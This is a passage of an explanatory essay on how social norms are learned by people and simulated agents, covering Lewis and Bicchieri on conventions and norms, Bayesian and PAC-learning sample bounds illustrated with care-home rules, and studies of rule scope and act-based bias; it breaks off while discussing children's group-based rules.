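# How learnable social norms are, and whether artificial agents can acquire them

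## What a social norm is and what there is to learn

Social norms are a community's shared standards for which behaviour is permitted, and its members uphold them through their responses to one another. They cover, for example, how close to stand to a stranger, what to wear to a funeral and how to speak to a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* treats them as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for different people in different situations. Every human culture has norms, but their content differs a great deal from place to place, so children, immigrants and new employees all have to learn the local ones. A machine that worked among people would have to learn them too. Some norms take an afternoon to learn, but others take years, and experienced members of the community still disagree about them.

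Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a test of whether AI agents can pick up unfamiliar norms, begin with a new member of staff on a first day in a care home. Nobody has written down where to walk without disrupting residents, when one may change the television channel, or how residents line up when snacks arrive. The newcomer works these things out by watching, and by noticing who gets corrected. Care homes have weightier rules as well, some of them on paper. Suppose the newcomer meets these four in the first week:

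- queue for snacks along the wall;
- do not disturb residents;
- treat residents with dignity;
- restrain a resident only when clinically necessary.

A *classification* is the judgement that a particular act does or does not violate one of these rules. A *sanction* is any response that penalises a violation, from a frown to exclusion from the group. Either can occur without the other. A colleague may decide that the newcomer did wrong and say nothing, and a tired supervisor may snap at someone who did nothing wrong. Li and colleagues use both to define a norm, as a public classification of behaviour backed by sanctions that others can observe. In their simulated communities, an agent can still perform the forbidden act, and a red cross then appears on the agent. A learner therefore cannot infer what the community permits from what the environment makes possible. The same is true in the care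 home, where nothing physically prevents a resident from queueing in the middle of the room.

### Conventions and norms

The snack queue could just as well have formed by the window. The philosopher David Lewis put this sort of arbitrariness at the centre of his book *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in several ways and all gain if they do. Suppose two residents can each line up at the wall or at the window, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they do not. If both choose the wall, neither gains by switching alone, so the combination is stable. The same is true if both choose the window. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium. The two equilibria have equal payoffs, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer either one.

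For Lewis a convention is a solution to a recurring problem of this kind that keeps itself going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his analysis clause by clause. A regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention when, in any instance of the situation:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
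4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer general conformity to some alternative, incompatible regularity, provided that at least all but one conformed to that instead.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version uses "almost everyone" instead of the "everyone" used here, so a convention can survive occasional lapses.

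The fifth clause makes the regularity arbitrary. If another regularity would have served equally well, the newcomer can't work out that she should go to the wall just by thinking about snacks. She has to see the queue or hear about it. Once she has seen it, though, there may be little left to understand.

Nearly every part of this analysis has drawn objections. The most important one here is that Lewis describes what people do but leaves out what they *should* do. Margaret Gilbert gives the example of a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, which hardly anybody still follows. People in that circle may still feel that one ought to write. Lewis's reply was that once others expect and prefer that I conform, I have reason to do so, and they will tend to reproach me if I don't, so conventions tend to become norms. Gilbert answered that a tendency is not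 enough, because rational agents could in principle keep up a Lewisian convention without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distinguish conventions from norms. A *convention* is a regularity that people follow because others do, when a different one would have worked as well. The snack queue could start as a mere convention and become a social norm after somebody is told off for standing at the window. *Convention for One Thought (2026)*, which still regards Lewis's account as arguably the received view, separates the two further by arguing that a single person can have conventions, coordinating with her past and future selves.

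In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, Cristina Bicchieri thinks we need social norms where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. For example, two night workers can each answer their share of the call bells or leave them to the other. With Bicchieri's payoffs, each gets 3 if both work and 1 if both shirk; if only one shirks, the shirker gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each gets more by shirking, whatever the other does, so two people who care only about these payoffs end up with 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it contains no coordination problem for a convention to solve.

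A norm of pulling one's weight changes the game for a worker who follows it. She most prefers that both work, then that both shirk, then that she shirks alone, and last that she works alone. Her best reply is now to work if her colleague works and shirk if her colleague shirks. She cannot be sure which kind of colleague she has, so she acts on what she expects and revises that expectation as the night goes on. Bicchieri uses this to explain why cooperation in experiments often starts high and falls steeply once a few players defect.

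By Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to situations of a given type, and prefer to follow it in those situations if they hold two beliefs. The first, an *empirical expectation*, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a *normative expectation*, is that enough other people expect them to follow it; some members prefer to follow it only if they also believe that those others want them to conform and may sanction them. Bicchieri offers this definition as a rational reconstruction. She does not claim that people consciously check these conditions, and she stresses that much conformity is automatic.

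Under this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody is visibly following it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers close to starvation, who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid the duty to share. They were not breaking a norm of reciprocity, but hiding to avoid these obligations makes little sense unless they had such a norm.

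The conditional preference also distinguishes social norms from habits and moral rules. Wearing a coat in winter is a habit, because people would keep doing it even if everyone else stopped. A nurse who would never humiliate a resident, however her colleagues behaved, is following a moral norm in Bicchieri's terms. Another nurse may be gentle because her colleagues are, and would treat residents more roughly on a ward where others did. She is following a social norm, though on an ordinary day nobody could tell the two nurses apart.

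### What people do and what they think ought to be done

Bicchieri calls a pattern of behaviour a *descriptive norm* when people hold only the empirical expectation. Fashion is the standard example, since people dress as others do in order to fit in, but nobody blames them if they don't. The same behaviour can be a descriptive norm in one group and a social norm in another. Office workers can choose whether to dress casually on Fridays, for example, whereas a street gang may punish members who break its dress code. The word "ought" doesn't settle which kind of norm is involved, because "You ought to keep clear of the food trolley" may be practical advice about avoiding injury.

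What people do, what they approve of, and what they believe others approve of can all differ. Bribery can be widespread in a country where most people condemn it. When researchers interviewed landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, every one of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call a stronger form of this misjudgment *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people privately dislike a practice but all conform to it in public, and each assumes the others conform because they approve. If the care workers in a home all talk to each other over residents' heads at mealtimes, and each privately thinks it rude, a newcomer who copies them will learn the practice accurately but have a mistaken idea of what her colleagues think of it.

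So a record of behaviour is not enough, however long it is. The newcomer also needs evidence about approval, which might come from corrections, embarrassed apologies or remarks about absent people. Human learners do not separate these two kinds of evidence as sharply as the theory does. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes an experiment by Bear and Knobe in which adults learned about a fictional hunting tool, the "stagnar", from examples that gave its length and how good that length was for hunting. Afterwards, their idea of a normal stagnar blended the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths that worked best. This is indirect evidence about social norms, since it concerns a tool rather than conduct. But Heyes also cites a survey in 30 European countries in which people's ratings of how common questionable behaviours were, such as paying cash to avoid tax, were positively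 correlated with their ratings of how justifiable those behaviours were. Assuming that common behaviour is right is probably a decent shortcut in a well-run home, but it would mislead a newcomer to the home where everybody talks over the residents.

### Four sources of difficulty

The four care-home rules are hard to learn in different ways. The snack queue is a *procedural norm*, which means that applying it depends on plainly observable features such as place, order or timing. It is hard to learn only because there are so many features to choose from. A newcomer who sees six residents along a wall cannot yet tell whether the rule is to stand by the wall or to keep away from the door, whether it binds staff as well, or whether it applies only in the afternoon. A few well-chosen observations would answer these questions, and after that anyone who can see the room can apply the rule.

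"Do not disturb residents" has no such list of features. Vacuuming at two o'clock disturbs a sleeping resident but may be welcome company for the one next door. Waking someone for essential medicine disturbs them in the plain sense of the word, but nobody objects. To sort new cases, the newcomer needs some idea of the rule's purpose, which may be to protect residents' rest or their control over their own rooms. An *interpretive norm* is one that people cannot apply to new cases without a view of its purpose or of the meaning of its terms. Guessing at purposes is risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that the goal a norm serves is usually not the reason it arose, and that many inefficient or widely disliked norms persist.

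This rule is also a prohibition, which makes it harder to learn. Bicchieri observes that we mostly do not see the behaviour that a prohibition rules out, and that its absence may have another explanation. If no one ever sings in the corridor, singing may be forbidden, or people may just not feel like it. Learning is therefore slow and happens by trial and error, as people who have lived abroad will recognise.

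With dignity the trouble lies in the term itself. A care worker calls an elderly resident "sweetheart". One experienced colleague hears warmth and another hears condescension, and they agree completely about what the worker said and how she said it. This is a *contested classification*, where competent members of the community differ over the verdict while agreeing on the plain facts. More observation may not help the newcomer much here, because what she observes is the disagreement. (Communities sometimes hand such questions to a *classification institution*, a body or practice whose verdicts they treat as settling the matter.)

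Staff might agree well enough on what the restraint rule is for and still find it hard to apply, because applying it depends on seeing things that an untrained person misses. They have to judge whether the resident is agitated because of pain, an infection or fear, whether the agitation would pass if someone sat with him, and what restraint would do to him in particular. The newcomer could watch a dozen correct decisions without learning what made them correct.

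These are differences of degree, and one norm can combine several of them. When a resident arrives in a wheelchair that does not fit along the wall, applying the queue rule means considering its purpose. The dignity rule has parts that are nearly procedural, like knocking before entering. The restraint rule contains a disputable term, since people may disagree about whether a raised bed rail counts as restraint, but it may also have a procedural part, such as a form to sign. Conventions also vary by degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argue that a solution to a coordination problem can be more or less arbitrary, depending on how likely it was to emerge and how likely it is to last.

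Written norms are not necessarily easier to learn than unwritten ones. Heyes notes that societies codify some norms in law, while hardly any member of a group could articulate others, such as how much eye contact is appropriate with a superior. Yet a newcomer can observe eye contact directly. A policy manual can state in one line that restraint must be "clinically necessary", but reading that line teaches a newcomer very little about when to restrain someone.

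### What a learner can achieve

When a manager says that a new employee has learned the rules, that could mean any of four things. First, she may be able to *predict verdicts*, which means saying in advance whether her colleagues would count an act as a violation. A visiting anthropologist or a thief could get very good at this without intending to conform.

She may *comply* with the norm. This takes more than prediction because she has to notice during a busy shift that the rule applies, and then act on it. But it can also take less knowledge, since someone who always stands behind the last person in line will never break the queue rule and may not know it exists.

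She may *sanction others appropriately*, responding to the right act by the right person with the right force. A sharp word is reasonable when a colleague pushes past the queue, but not when a resident with dementia wanders to the front. Heyes gives sanctioning more weight than many psychologists do. She objects to defining norms as rules in the head, since nobody knows what form such a rule would take there, and instead defines normativity by three kinds of behaviour: complying, enforcing, and commenting on what people do.

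Finally, the newcomer may *accept* the norm, which goes beyond predicting or matching it: she treats it as a reason for her own conduct and for criticising others. Bicchieri separates three motives for compliance: fear of sanctions, the wish to please, and the belief that other people's expectations are well founded. The first two weaken when nobody will find out, so the newcomer's conduct on one unobserved night shift is better evidence for distinguishing them from the third than her conduct over a month of supervised days. Bicchieri also points out that a person can recognise that others punish a violation without accepting the norm, but must accept it to regard the punishment as legitimate. It is disputed whether acceptance is anything more than a rich enough pattern of the other three.

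Research on artificial agents usually targets something narrower. Li and colleagues aim for *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that drew them, and adjust one's conduct accordingly, including how one sanctions others. An agent could have this ability without accepting any norm. They use separate training tasks for identifying the operative norm among candidates, choosing a permissible action, and judging whether another agent's proposed action would break the norm.

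*Learnability* is how much evidence, and of what kind, a learner needs to apply a norm correctly to new cases. The cases must be new because a learner could get old ones right just by memorising the verdicts. The amount of evidence, which formal theories express as a number of examples, depends on what the learner already knows, so someone who has worked in three other care homes will need less. The kind of evidence matters at least as much, since seeing a hundred orderly queues may teach less than one reprimand, and neither can replace supervised practice with agitated residents. Applying the snack queue norm correctly means agreeing with a verdict that all the staff share. Staff disagree about dignity, so a learner's score on that norm will depend on whose verdicts the examiner counts.

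## What makes a norm easy or hard to learn

How much evidence a newcomer needs depends on which rules she considers possible. One look is enough if she already knows that the snack queue forms either by the wall or by the window, but she could watch for weeks if she thinks the rule might depend on the weekday, the menu or the colour of a resident's clothes. Learning theorists call the set of rules a learner can consider her *hypothesis space*. Bayesian theory gives the probability of each rule in that set given the evidence. Statistical learning theory gives a number of examples that will be enough to learn the rule, whichever one is true.

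### Narrow rules and wide rules

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives each candidate before seeing any evidence. For each candidate she also needs a *likelihood*, which is how probable her evidence would be if that candidate were the real rule. Bayes's rule multiplies the two, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(rule | evidence) = P(evidence | rule) × P(rule) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

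Suppose the newcomer is considering two rules for what "do not disturb residents" covers. The narrow rule forbids noise near bedrooms during rest hours, which covers four kinds of incident: vacuuming, loud radios, shouting and rattling trolleys. The wide rule forbids anything that intrudes on residents' rest, which covers those four and six quiet ones, such as switching on a light or opening the curtains. Her supervisor mentions three incidents that led to reprimands, involving a vacuum cleaner, a radio and a trolley, and all three fit both rules.

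They do not support both rules equally, though. If the supervisor picks her examples at random from the kinds of incident the rule covers, each one had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the wide one. For three independent examples the likelihoods are 1/4³ = 1/64 and 1/10³ = 1/1000. With equal priors, the probability of the narrow rule is

(1/64) ÷ (1/64 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.94.

If a rule covers k kinds of incident, the likelihood of n examples that all fit it is (1/k)ⁿ, so each example multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by 10/4. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.71, then 0.86, then 0.94, because under the wide rule it would be a bit of a coincidence for all three incidents to be noisy. The *size principle* is that, among rules that fit all the examples, the one that covers least becomes more probable with each example, and its advantage grows exponentially. But a single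 reprimand for opening the curtains would reduce the narrow rule's likelihood to zero.

*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the odds favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1.

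The size principle is sound when someone has picked examples of violations to show the newcomer, but it can mislead her when she has just come across them. If she had seen the vacuuming, the radio and the trolley by chance while walking the corridors, each would have been just as likely to occur under either rule, and either rule would have led to a reprimand. The examples would therefore not have changed the odds between the two rules. Seeing somebody switch on a light without being reprimanded would help her, because it counts directly against the wide rule.

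Several philosophers and psychologists have taken up the principle because norms are often taught with picked examples. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that it explains how children could use scant and ambiguous evidence to learn rules narrower than a utilitarian would want. May explains the reasoning using promises. Adults correct a child for breaking her own promises, which fits both a rule against breaking promises and a rule to minimise promise-breaking by anybody. The child's own broken promises are a small subset of all broken promises, so each correction makes the first rule more probable.

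Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, apply the size principle to the question of whom a norm binds. They think any account of this must explain how people infer a norm's scope from very few cases when, outside the law, hardly anyone tells them who is exempt. They imagine an island with two groups, where equal proportions of each group wear ribbons, and a learner who sees four ribbon-wearers from one group labelled as rule-breakers. If that group makes up 20% of the island, the size principle favours a rule that binds only that group over one that binds everyone by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. If it makes up 80%, the odds are only about 2.4 to 1. In the experiment, adults shifted in the predicted direction but favoured inclusive rules more than an unbiased Bayesian would.

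The prior can represent a bias of that kind. If the newcomer initially considers the wide rule ten times as probable as the narrow one, the same three noisy incidents raise the probability of the narrow rule only to 0.61, and it takes six to raise it past 0.94. Priors may themselves come from experience. May describes Nichols's idea of an "overhypothesis", a belief about what rules are generally like. Someone who has found that most rules concern her own acts will expect the next one to do so too. Three years in other care homes would give our newcomer, among other things, a belief of this kind.

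May also questions how far this goes, because many ordinary wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Learners must therefore often end up with wide rules. The size principle allows for this, since one example outside the narrow rule is enough to exclude it, but someone has to give the learner that example.

### How many examples are enough

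The size principle compares particular candidates on particular evidence. A manager planning an induction might instead want a guarantee in advance that, after a certain number of examples, the newcomer will almost certainly judge nearly all new cases correctly, whatever the rule is. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) derive such a guarantee for a finite hypothesis space in the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. It needs two tolerances: ε, the share of new cases the learner may get wrong, and δ, the probability that her examples were so unrepresentative that she gets more than that share wrong. A learner with this guarantee is "probably approximately correct", so the approach is called PAC learning.

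The derivation takes three steps. Call a candidate bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than a fraction ε of cases.

1. A bad candidate agrees with any one random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad candidates, where |H| is the size of the hypothesis space. The probability that *any* of them agrees with all m examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm).
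3. Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the newcomer can adopt any candidate that fits them all. Suppose she has 50 candidate norms and wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 95% of new cases right, so both tolerances are 0.05. She needs (3.91 + 3.00)/0.05 examples, which rounds up to 139.

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so going from 50 candidates to 100 adds only 14 examples. Without a list of candidates, the learner may need far more. Suppose a case has ten yes/no features (is it afternoon, is the person staff, is the door open, and so on) and the newcomer will consider any rule about them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of features, and a rule may permit or forbid each combination separately, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. The formula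 then gives about 14,256 examples. If she assumes instead that the rule is a simple list of conditions, with each feature required, ruled out or irrelevant, she has about 59,000 candidates and needs 280 examples.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- the examples are independent draws from the same mix of cases that the learner will later face;
- the true rule is among her candidates;
- every example comes with the correct verdict;
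- she can find a candidate that fits them all.

These figures are also upper bounds. They are enough for any mix of cases and any way of choosing among the candidates that fit, so a particular learner may need far fewer cases. If the newcomer could ask a colleague about cases she chose herself, and each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates, she could identify which of the 50 norms was in force with six questions. The figure of 14,256 is particularly loose, since there are only 1,024 possible combinations. If all of them were equally common, about 3,070 random cases would cover 95% of them on average.

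But she could do no more than cover the combinations, because a learner who considers every possible rule equally can infer nothing about unseen combinations from the verdicts on those she has seen. The textbook's "no free lunch" theorem sets a lower limit on the resulting error. For any learner with fewer than 512 examples of our 1,024 combinations, there is some rule and some mix of cases for which she has at least a one in seven chance of misjudging an eighth or more of later cases, even though a learner with different assumptions would have learned that rule easily. So a learner has to assume something. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the resulting trade-off, in which a small hypothesis space makes her less likely to fit accidents in the examples but may not contain anything close to the true rule.

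A real community has many norms at once, which increases the computation needed to learn them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a simulated learner with 68 candidate norms, any number of which might hold together, making 2⁶⁸ possible sets. By the formula above, the learner would still need only about 1,003 examples, but no computer could check every set. The learner therefore updated its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one. This made the calculation feasible but caused some of the mistakes described below.

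### Noisy verdicts and split verdicts

So far, the learner could eliminate a candidate rule as soon as it disagreed with one verdict. That no longer works if supervisors sometimes snap at innocent people or miss real violations, because even the true rule will then disagree with some verdicts. Instead, she has to estimate how often each candidate disagrees with the verdicts and choose the one that disagrees least often.

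That takes a lot more evidence. To come within ε of the best candidate, she needs every candidate's observed error rate to be within ε/2 of its true rate. The usual way to guarantee this for all of them at once is a *uniform-convergence bound*, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive from a standard inequality about how far averages stray from their expected values:

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) ÷ ε².

With 50 candidates and both tolerances again at 0.05, the upper bound is about 6,081 examples, compared with 139 when the verdicts are clean. Most of the increase comes from squaring ε. The bound still assumes independent examples, but it no longer requires the true rule to be on the list. The guarantee is weaker as a result, because the learner ends up close to the best candidate on her list, which may not be good.

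Averaging over more examples removes the effect of random errors but not of real disagreement. Suppose that whenever a care worker calls a resident "sweetheart", 70% of experienced colleagues find it acceptable and 30% do not. A rule that gives one verdict per case can match at most 70% of their judgements, by always answering "acceptable", however many examples went into choosing it. Learning theorists call the rule that always gives the more common verdict the *Bayes optimal predictor*, and no other rule has a lower error. A learner who instead says "acceptable" at random 70% of the time will match a randomly chosen colleague with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

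The ceiling applies only to matching single verdicts, though. With enough examples, the newcomer could learn that colleagues split 70 to 30, which is an accurate thing to know about them. She might also learn to predict what each colleague will say. (Why competent people disagree over such terms is a separate matter, and it affects whether 70% should count as a failure at all.)

The ceiling also depends on what the learner can perceive. The textbook's running example is someone learning to pick tasty papayas by colour and softness, when two papayas alike in both may taste different. The difference looks random to that learner, but another feature might explain it completely. Similarly, a 70/30 split in a newcomer's records could mean that the experts disagree, or that they agree and are responding to something she has not noticed.

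### Learning from permitted behaviour alone

On most days nobody breaks a rule, and a newcomer sees only acceptable behaviour. If a colleague opens the curtains at two o'clock and nobody minds, she can probably discard any candidate norm that forbids it. Li and colleagues make the same point about their simulated communities, where compliant behaviour narrows the candidates. But compliant behaviour cannot easily establish a prohibition, because every permitted act she sees also fits the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden.

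The evidence for a prohibition is that people don't do the forbidden thing, and it is stronger the more often they would do it if allowed. Suppose staff would sing in the corridor on one afternoon in a hundred if allowed, and never if forbidden. A hundred afternoons without singing are then 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as probable under a prohibition, which is weak evidence for three months of watching. If staff would take cakes left over from the residents' tea on three days in ten when allowed, and never when forbidden, ten days of untouched cakes are 1/0.7¹⁰, or about 35, times as probable under a prohibition. To learn prohibitions this way, the newcomer needs a fair idea of what people want to do.

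Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built their learner around this idea. It watched three experienced agents gather apples in a small simulated world where a river slowly filled with dirt. The agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and nobody sanctioned anybody. The learner assumed that the others were pursuing rewards and shared some set of norms, so when an agent passed up apples it could easily have taken, the learner raised the probability of a norm against taking them. Within 300 steps it assigned a high probability to most of the five norms, whereas methods that adjust habits without representing rules had taken millions.

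The learner also became confident of many norms that did not exist. After 75 steps, it had found a quarter of the real norms, and 47% of the norms it accepted were real. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody ever moved then, because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. Other false norms overlapped with real ones, and the learner could not tell them apart because it judged each norm separately.

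The size principle suggests why watching more did not fix this. A stricter rule permits fewer kinds of act, so each permitted act is slightly more probable under that rule. Suppose there are twenty equally common kinds of act, and a learner is comparing a rule that permits all of them with one that forbids only singing. Each act she sees other than singing multiplies the odds in favour of the prohibition by 20/19, and 45 such acts multiply them by about ten. Examples of permitted conduct therefore push her towards wide prohibitions, whereas examples of violations push her towards narrow ones. If singing is merely unpopular and she has not allowed for that, she will become increasingly confident that it is forbidden.

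A sensible prior would make norms easier to learn. According to May, both Nichols and the moral psychologist John Mikhail appeal to a *closure principle*, by which people assume an act is permitted unless a rule forbids it. Mikhail thinks the principle is innate, while Nichols argues that children could learn it from the way adults teach. If adults point out what is forbidden, their silence about an act is evidence that it is permitted.

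Sanctions help much more. Suppose colleagues tell off a singer 80% of the time if singing is forbidden and 5% of the time if it is allowed, perhaps because someone has a headache. One telling-off then multiplies the odds that singing is forbidden by 16. On the earlier assumptions, about 276 silent afternoons would have the same effect. An unsanctioned song favours permission by nearly five to one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, who left sanctions out of their experiments, point out that a sanction also gives people a motive to comply, and that this effect needs to be studied separately from the effect on learning.

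A learner who sees an act sanctioned still has to work out what was wrong with it. In the island scenario used by Partington and colleagues, the learner hears that a hat-wearing member of one group is breaking a rule. The rule could apply to everyone who wears a hat, to everyone in that group, or only to members of that group who wear hats. The learner needs more cases to tell these possibilities apart, such as a member of that group without a hat or a member of the other group with one.

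### Rare violations, late sanctions and changing norms

The sample-size bounds measure error by how often it occurs, so they are a poor guide to norms about rare events. Suppose that one situation in a thousand calls for the restraint rule. A newcomer who has never heard of the rule will still judge 99.9% of situations correctly, so she counts as approximately correct at a tolerance of 0.05. If she tightens the tolerance to 0.0005, so that she must get at least half of the rare cases right, the noiseless bound for 50 candidates rises from 139 examples to 13,816. She would have to watch about 2,995 situations just to be 95% sure of seeing one that calls for restraint. She could instead count serious mistakes more heavily, but that also requires more examples. In the bound for noisy verdicts, making the worst mistake count ten times as much at the same tolerance multiplies the number of examples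 by a hundred.

Experiment designers can avoid this problem by including violations. In every learning period, Li and colleagues included at least one agent that broke the norm. A good induction course similarly takes trainees through cases they might not meet for a year.

Obligations pose a similar problem, because someone has to trigger a duty before an observer can see anyone perform it. One norm in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's world required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers often had to chase the cleaner to pay, and many payments failed. The learner took these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist, and after 300 steps it gave the norm a probability of only about 0.4.

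A delayed sanction makes it harder to tell which act was wrong. If the supervisor only says at the end of a shift that something went wrong, the newcomer has one verdict for perhaps a hundred acts. She can still use the noiseless bound by treating each shift as a single example, but she then needs 139 shifts, and she learns to recognise shifts that contain a violation rather than the violating acts themselves. If she guesses which act was to blame, she introduces errors into her examples and needs the much larger number required for noisy verdicts.

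Changes in the norm do more damage, because the bounds assume that past and future examples follow the same rule. If only the mix of cases changes, say because the home admits more residents with dementia, the guarantee largely holds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set an exercise to prove that the noiseless bound still applies if the rule stays fixed and the learner measures her error over the average mix. But if a new manager replaces the rule, a learner who discarded every candidate that conflicted with an example may have discarded the new rule. She has to forget some of her old evidence, which leaves her fewer examples to learn from. If the rule changes every hundred examples, the best guarantee that the noiseless bound gives for 50 candidates is an error of at most about 7%, which she reaches just as the rule changes again.

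Norms may also change because they are hard to learn. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated populations in which agents died and novices replaced them. A lifespan of 50 steps was enough to pass on a ban on eating too many apples, which every agent obeyed all the time. Duties tied to a role were much harder to pass on, since a novice might have only one agent to learn from, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. The agents' method of choosing which norms to follow also often led them to drop a duty halfway through. Each dropped duty left other agents with less to learn from, and the population eventually forgot all the obligations it had started with.

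### What more data cannot supply

A norm is easiest to learn when it is already among the learner's candidates, those candidates are few or well ordered, and the learner can perceive the features the norm depends on. It also helps if competent people agree about cases and the norm stays the same for long enough to be learned. Learning is easier still when cases that distinguish the norm from its rivals come up often and people respond promptly to the right act. The snack queue has nearly all of these properties.

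More data of the same kind can eliminate candidate norms and average out random mistakes, but it cannot add a candidate that the learner is unable to consider. At best, when everything on her list fits badly, she finds out that the list is wrong. More data also cannot make people agree about dignity or teach her to see that an agitated resident is in pain, and she will not learn what happens to someone who sings by observing more quiet afternoons. Waiting for data is harmful if the norm is changing in the meantime. Philosophers have long worried that any finite set of examples fits many rules that diverge later on, so something other than the examples must always select among them. The mathematics here agrees to the extent that it uses the prior and the hypothesis space to make that selection, but it does not specify where a learner should get either.

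## How people acquire norms

Researchers agree that children have to learn local norms, such as where to queue for snacks, but disagree about where people get their candidate norms and their idea of which ones are likely. Nativists think that humans inherit much of this structure genetically. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his collaborators think that people learn it, using the same kind of statistical reasoning that helps children learn what words mean. Cecilia Heyes thinks that genes supply general-purpose learning mechanisms and that children build specialised ones through their dealings with other people.

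### Acts and omissions

Suppose a supervisor tells our newcomer that a colleague broke a rule by opening the garden gate, and explains that residents with dementia can wander out. The rule might forbid staff only to open the gate, or it might also forbid them to leave it open, in which case someone who walked past without closing it broke the rule too. An *act-based* rule prohibits producing an outcome, while a *consequence-based* rule also prohibits allowing it.

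People lean heavily towards the act-based reading. In experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants inferred that the rule was act-based after seeing one sample violation, in which somebody intentionally caused the outcome. A blog post about that research, *Learning social rules* (2016), adds that participants counted failing to prevent the outcome as a violation only if the training examples had included such failures.

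Nichols and colleagues explain this with the size principle, which favours the narrower of two rules that fit the examples. But the principle has little effect until people have seen several examples. If the consequence-based rule covers twice as many kinds of incident, one randomly picked example raises the probability of the act-based rule from 0.5 to only 0.67, and four raise it to 0.94. People who are confident after one example must have expected an act-based rule from the start.

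Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that this expectation is itself learned. Most of the rules people meet are act-based, so people form an overhypothesis that rules are act-based and apply it to new ones. In the first study, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based ones, then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, participants who read examples of strict-liability laws, under which a person can be guilty because of an accident, were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

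A simple model produces the same pattern. Let a learner begin with no idea what share of rules are consequence-based, so that every share from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. If k of the first n rules turn out to be consequence-based, the probability that the next one will be is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

After one consequence-based rule this comes to 2/3, and after three it comes to 4/5. After three act-based rules it is 1/5.

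But people who take part in experiments have already learned many rules. Someone who has learned a hundred, ninety of them act-based, should give the next one a probability of about 0.11 of being consequence-based, and three more consequence-based rules should raise that only to 0.13. If three examples in an experiment can noticeably change what people expect, people probably treat the experimenters' rules as a separate family, much as a nurse might expect the rules of a new ward to resemble one another. The studies show that evidence can change the expectation, but not how children first acquire it, since an innate default that experience can adjust would shift in the same way. Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might acquire the bias by learning, which seems right.

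People also have to decide whether acts that no rule mentions are allowed. Nichols and Gaus tested how they do this in *Unspoken Rules* (2018). Participants trained on prohibitions inferred that anything else was allowed, and those trained on permissions inferred that anything else was forbidden. This fits Nichols's view that people learn such a default, called a closure principle, from how others teach them. For example, a list of what staff may do in the medicine room suggests that they may not do anything else. Participants who learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that other acts were allowed, though less so if the act was potentially harmful. A learning theory still has to explain this preference for liberty, and an innate principle is one candidate.

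### Whom a rule binds

Most rules apply only to some people. Only cashiers may take money from the till, and only nurses may open the medicine cupboard in a care home. According to a popular account, children learn these limits because they are tribal, meaning that when they see a group do something, they automatically conclude that its members ought to do it and that the rule applies only to them. In studies by Roberts and colleagues, children heard that imaginary creatures called Hibbles ate red berries while others, called Glerks, ate purple ones. Most children between 3 and 12 then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries.

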